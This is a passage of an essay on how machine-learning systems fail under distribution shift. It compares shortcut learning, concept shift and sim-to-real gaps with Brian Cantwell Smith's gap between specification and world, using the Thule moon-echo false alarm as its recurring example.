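The bird classifier's failure is more like that of Smith's factoring program, which returned 1 and 14. People wanted a network that recognises ducks anywhere, but they trained it to make few mistakes on average, and it did. Smith would have called that a gap between what people want and what they specify. Part of the failure also came from the learner, and in a hand-written program we would call that part a bug. Retraining the last layer showed that the network already had good features for the birds.

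The argument from the three premises therefore doesn't cover every failure caused by a shortcut. It does apply when a shift makes the shortcut worse, for instance if most of the ducks move to lawns.

A recent case from radio astronomy seems to combine the two faults. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) examines a program that searches telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Designers normally validate such detectors on held-out data from the training distribution, although nobody knows what a real signal would look like. This program detected 55% of the signals in its baseline test but raised an alarm for 63% of the examples of one kind of radio interference, so an alarm was slightly better evidence of that interference than of a signal. One property of the input explained the false alarms, which suggests that the program had learned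 a shortcut. Testing on more data from the training distribution would not have exposed it. Like the moon at Thule, the interference was a source that the original validation did not cover.

A shift can weaken even answers that are still correct. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) describes a hypothetical system that diagnoses Covid but would give the same diagnosis to a patient with SARS. This does no harm while nobody has SARS, but once SARS patients start to arrive, even a correct diagnosis of Covid is partly luck. The officers at NORAD were in a similar position, because after the moon's first appearance they would have had reason to doubt a true alarm too.

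### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | What people assume | Who could have stated it | Can data show that it is false? | Same gap as at Thule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs keep arriving in the same proportions | Anyone who knows the site | Yes, without labels, given enough cases | Different |
| Novel support | Nothing of a new kind arrives | Someone who knows about the missing kind | Only once it arrives, and only if it looks unfamiliar | Same |
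| Concept shift | An input keeps the same correct answer | Whoever sets or observes the correct answers | Only with fresh labels | Same, unless only people's standards have changed |
| Spurious correlation | A feature stays linked to the answer | Often nobody, until someone finds out what the system relies on | Sometimes the training data already do | Partly the same |
| Sim-to-real gap | The simulator matches the world where it matters | The simulator's builders | Yes, through trials in the real setting | Same |

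Covariate shift fits all three premises, but it isn't much like the failure at Thule, because only the mix of pictures has changed. Such a change can also make random tests of ordinary software unreliable, but it doesn't affect a proof, which covers every permitted input, common or rare. Covariate shift is therefore an old problem with testing rather than a version of the problem with proofs.

The sim-to-real gap is the closest to what Smith described, because a conventional simulator is a model of the world that somebody wrote down. Concept shift resembles the satellite problem, in which a strong echo from high above the Arctic became less likely to mean a missile as more satellites went up. But concept shift can also happen when a customer changes the definition of a bruise, which makes the specification out of date even though the world hasn't changed.

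A further difference is that a learned system can have Smith's gap without the assurance that a proof gives about the program itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, which is what Smith would have expected. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. With learned systems, however, Bloomfield and Rushby think verification is weak too, because nobody understands in detail how the systems work. The developers of a general-purpose system also don't know what surroundings it will be used in.

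### Smith's later view

Smith returned to AI in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He thought learned systems had corrected a mistake by earlier AI researchers, who had assumed the world comes divided into clear-cut objects. Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes his example of a group of islands. Whether a small outcrop counts as an island may have no definite answer, but a learned system can use the details without settling the question.

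According to Elliott Hauser's review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith thought that people lost this advantage when they used such a system to label a picture or give a person a credit score. Reducing all that detail to one category repeated the older failure. The fruit classifier that called a tennis ball an apple is an example.

Smith called both generations of AI "reckoning", which he contrasted with "judgment". Suppose someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in a slot, but someone else has swapped the stick. The computer copies the file to the wrong one, because it can't distinguish the stick the person meant from whatever is in the slot. Similarly, the shed's classifier treats whatever is on the belt as an apple. Something with judgment, in Smith's sense, would recognise that when a description and the world disagree, the description must change, and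 it would care about the difference.

This somewhat supports the view that there is only one gap, since Smith thought neither kind of AI could hold its own descriptions to account. But he was now writing about what a machine understands rather than what a proof guarantees. Even an officer with excellent judgment could have trusted the Thule radar if nobody had told him about lunar echoes. And a two-sample test can reveal that a description no longer fits, even though the program running it doesn't understand or care about anything.

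### Whether the world has a distribution

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith (not Brian Cantwell Smith) take a more radical position. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, they argue that people can make predictive models of "only small portions of reality", because most systems don't behave regularly enough. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* concludes that AI with general human abilities is impossible. They argue that such AI would require a predictive model of the human brain, and that no mathematics can supply one for a system that complex.

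Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes their claim that for language "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". If so, the i.i.d. assumption has no fixed distribution to describe, which is a deeper problem than being false. One of their reasons is that averages over a complex system's behaviour lose information about it. The shed whose road for the season depends on a coin toss is a mild example. A full season on the smooth road gives an accurate average for that season but no information about the error rate on the rough road.

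Rapaport replies that they have shown at most that today's mathematics isn't enough, which doesn't rule out other methods. He also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model. Human drivers don't have one, and he thinks a driverless car should be judged by whether it has fewer serious accidents in total, even if some are of a new kind.

Waymo's record since then supports Rapaport on this point, as do AI forecasts of cyclone tracks, since the atmosphere is a complex system. AI forecasts of record-breaking weather are weaker, which shows that irregularity still sets limits. Rapaport's standard suits cars, where people can count accidents and compare the totals, but it would be a poor one for launch-on-warning, where a single accident of a new kind could be worse than everything the system had prevented.

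### Systems that have read about the moon

There is also an optimistic argument that the gap is closing, because fewer cases fall outside the training distribution as it broadens. A language model's training text covers almost everything people have written about, very likely including lunar echoes, the Thule alarm and Smith's paper.

Broad training evidently gives AI systems more than a stock of remembered cases. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. AI weather systems have forecast strong cyclones and heavy rain of a kind that their training data did not contain for the region, and GPT-6 Astra coped well with a new video game. AI has also solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics whose solutions were not in any training text.

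In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that however much data people train AI on, some things will remain outside it, and AI can't yet deal with them reliably. She illustrates this with a children's book about a museum that claims to show everything in the world, where the last door is labelled "Everything Else" and leads outside. Güven Güzeldere, who studies AI and consciousness, made a similar argument at a February 2026 event in Smith's memory. University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models fulfil Smith's critique rather than move beyond it.

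AI solved the mathematical problems even though they were new, which counts against the claim that it fails at anything new. But a mathematical problem is stated completely, so nothing outside the statement can change the answer, and this is rarely true of practical tasks. In Anthropic's security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 mistook real computers for a simulation, although its training text presumably described thousands of real attacks. The situation wasn't outside its knowledge, so more text of the same sort might not have helped.

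Breadth may also make the remaining gaps harder to find. Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2024 that language models might acquire implicit models of the world from their training text, which would explain both their surprising abilities and their irregular mistakes. The shed's staff know that their training set contains no pears, but nobody can read all of a language model's training text to find what is missing. A company that has used the model safely for a million requests still has to assume that the next million will be similar.

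Perhaps the best use of a language model's training on so much text is to review the assumptions behind other systems. A model trained on everything published by November 1957 would have had a good chance of flagging echoes from the moon to the Air Force. It would have had much less basis for flagging satellites, since launches had only just begun.
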